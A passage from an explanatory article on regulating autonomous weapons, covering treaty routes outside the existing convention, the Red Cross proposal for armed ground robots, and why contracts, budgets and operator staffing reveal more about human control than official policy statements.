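Supporters could negotiate a treaty outside this convention. Governments did so for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster bombs in 2008 because they could not get consensus inside it. In *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), Human Rights Watch had asked for a one-year mandate within the convention, and one of its advisers told the Guardian that countries can complete a treaty in 15 months. A treaty without the main military powers would not bind the armies most likely to build these weapons, but it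 could still discourage their allies and suppliers, as the mine treaty did for many years. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave the mine treaty in 2025, however, when the danger from Russia grew.

The Red Cross's proposal would draw usable distinctions between armed ground robots. It would ban a gun that fires at people on its own, restrict one that shoots down drones on its own, and place no new limits on one that an operator fires. The proposal would be hard to enforce because the same turret can often do all three, depending on its settings.

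### How much an official promise is worth

A written rule is useful even when its wording is vague. Designers can use it to decide what to build, and investigators can use it to judge a shooting. The British inquiry into the loss of the Tornado could name the Patriot crew's rules of engagement as one of the causes because the Army had written them down. A rule can also show that a government has thought about a problem. For example, the directive requires tests against a deceptive enemy.

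Official assurances need a close reading, though. The Pentagon told Bloomberg that its "AI technologies do not autonomously select or strike targets". That does not rule out automatic fire by the Phalanx gun, which uses no AI. Likewise, a human can be "in the loop" but have only two seconds to study a blurred picture.

Permissive rules predict practice no better than strict ones do. Written US policy has allowed for autonomous weapons since 2012, yet the country's project for drone-shooting gun mounts disqualifies any bidder who leaves out the human, and an operator has to approve each shot from the Marines' Bullfrog. These contract requirements are a better guide than that policy to the weapons troops will get.

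Budgets and staffing are also harder to misrepresent than policy. If an army says that its operators judge every shot, one can ask how many robots each operator runs, how long the operators trained, and how often testers have checked whether they reject false labels. An army that assigns twenty armed robots to one operator limits human control, whatever its directive requires.
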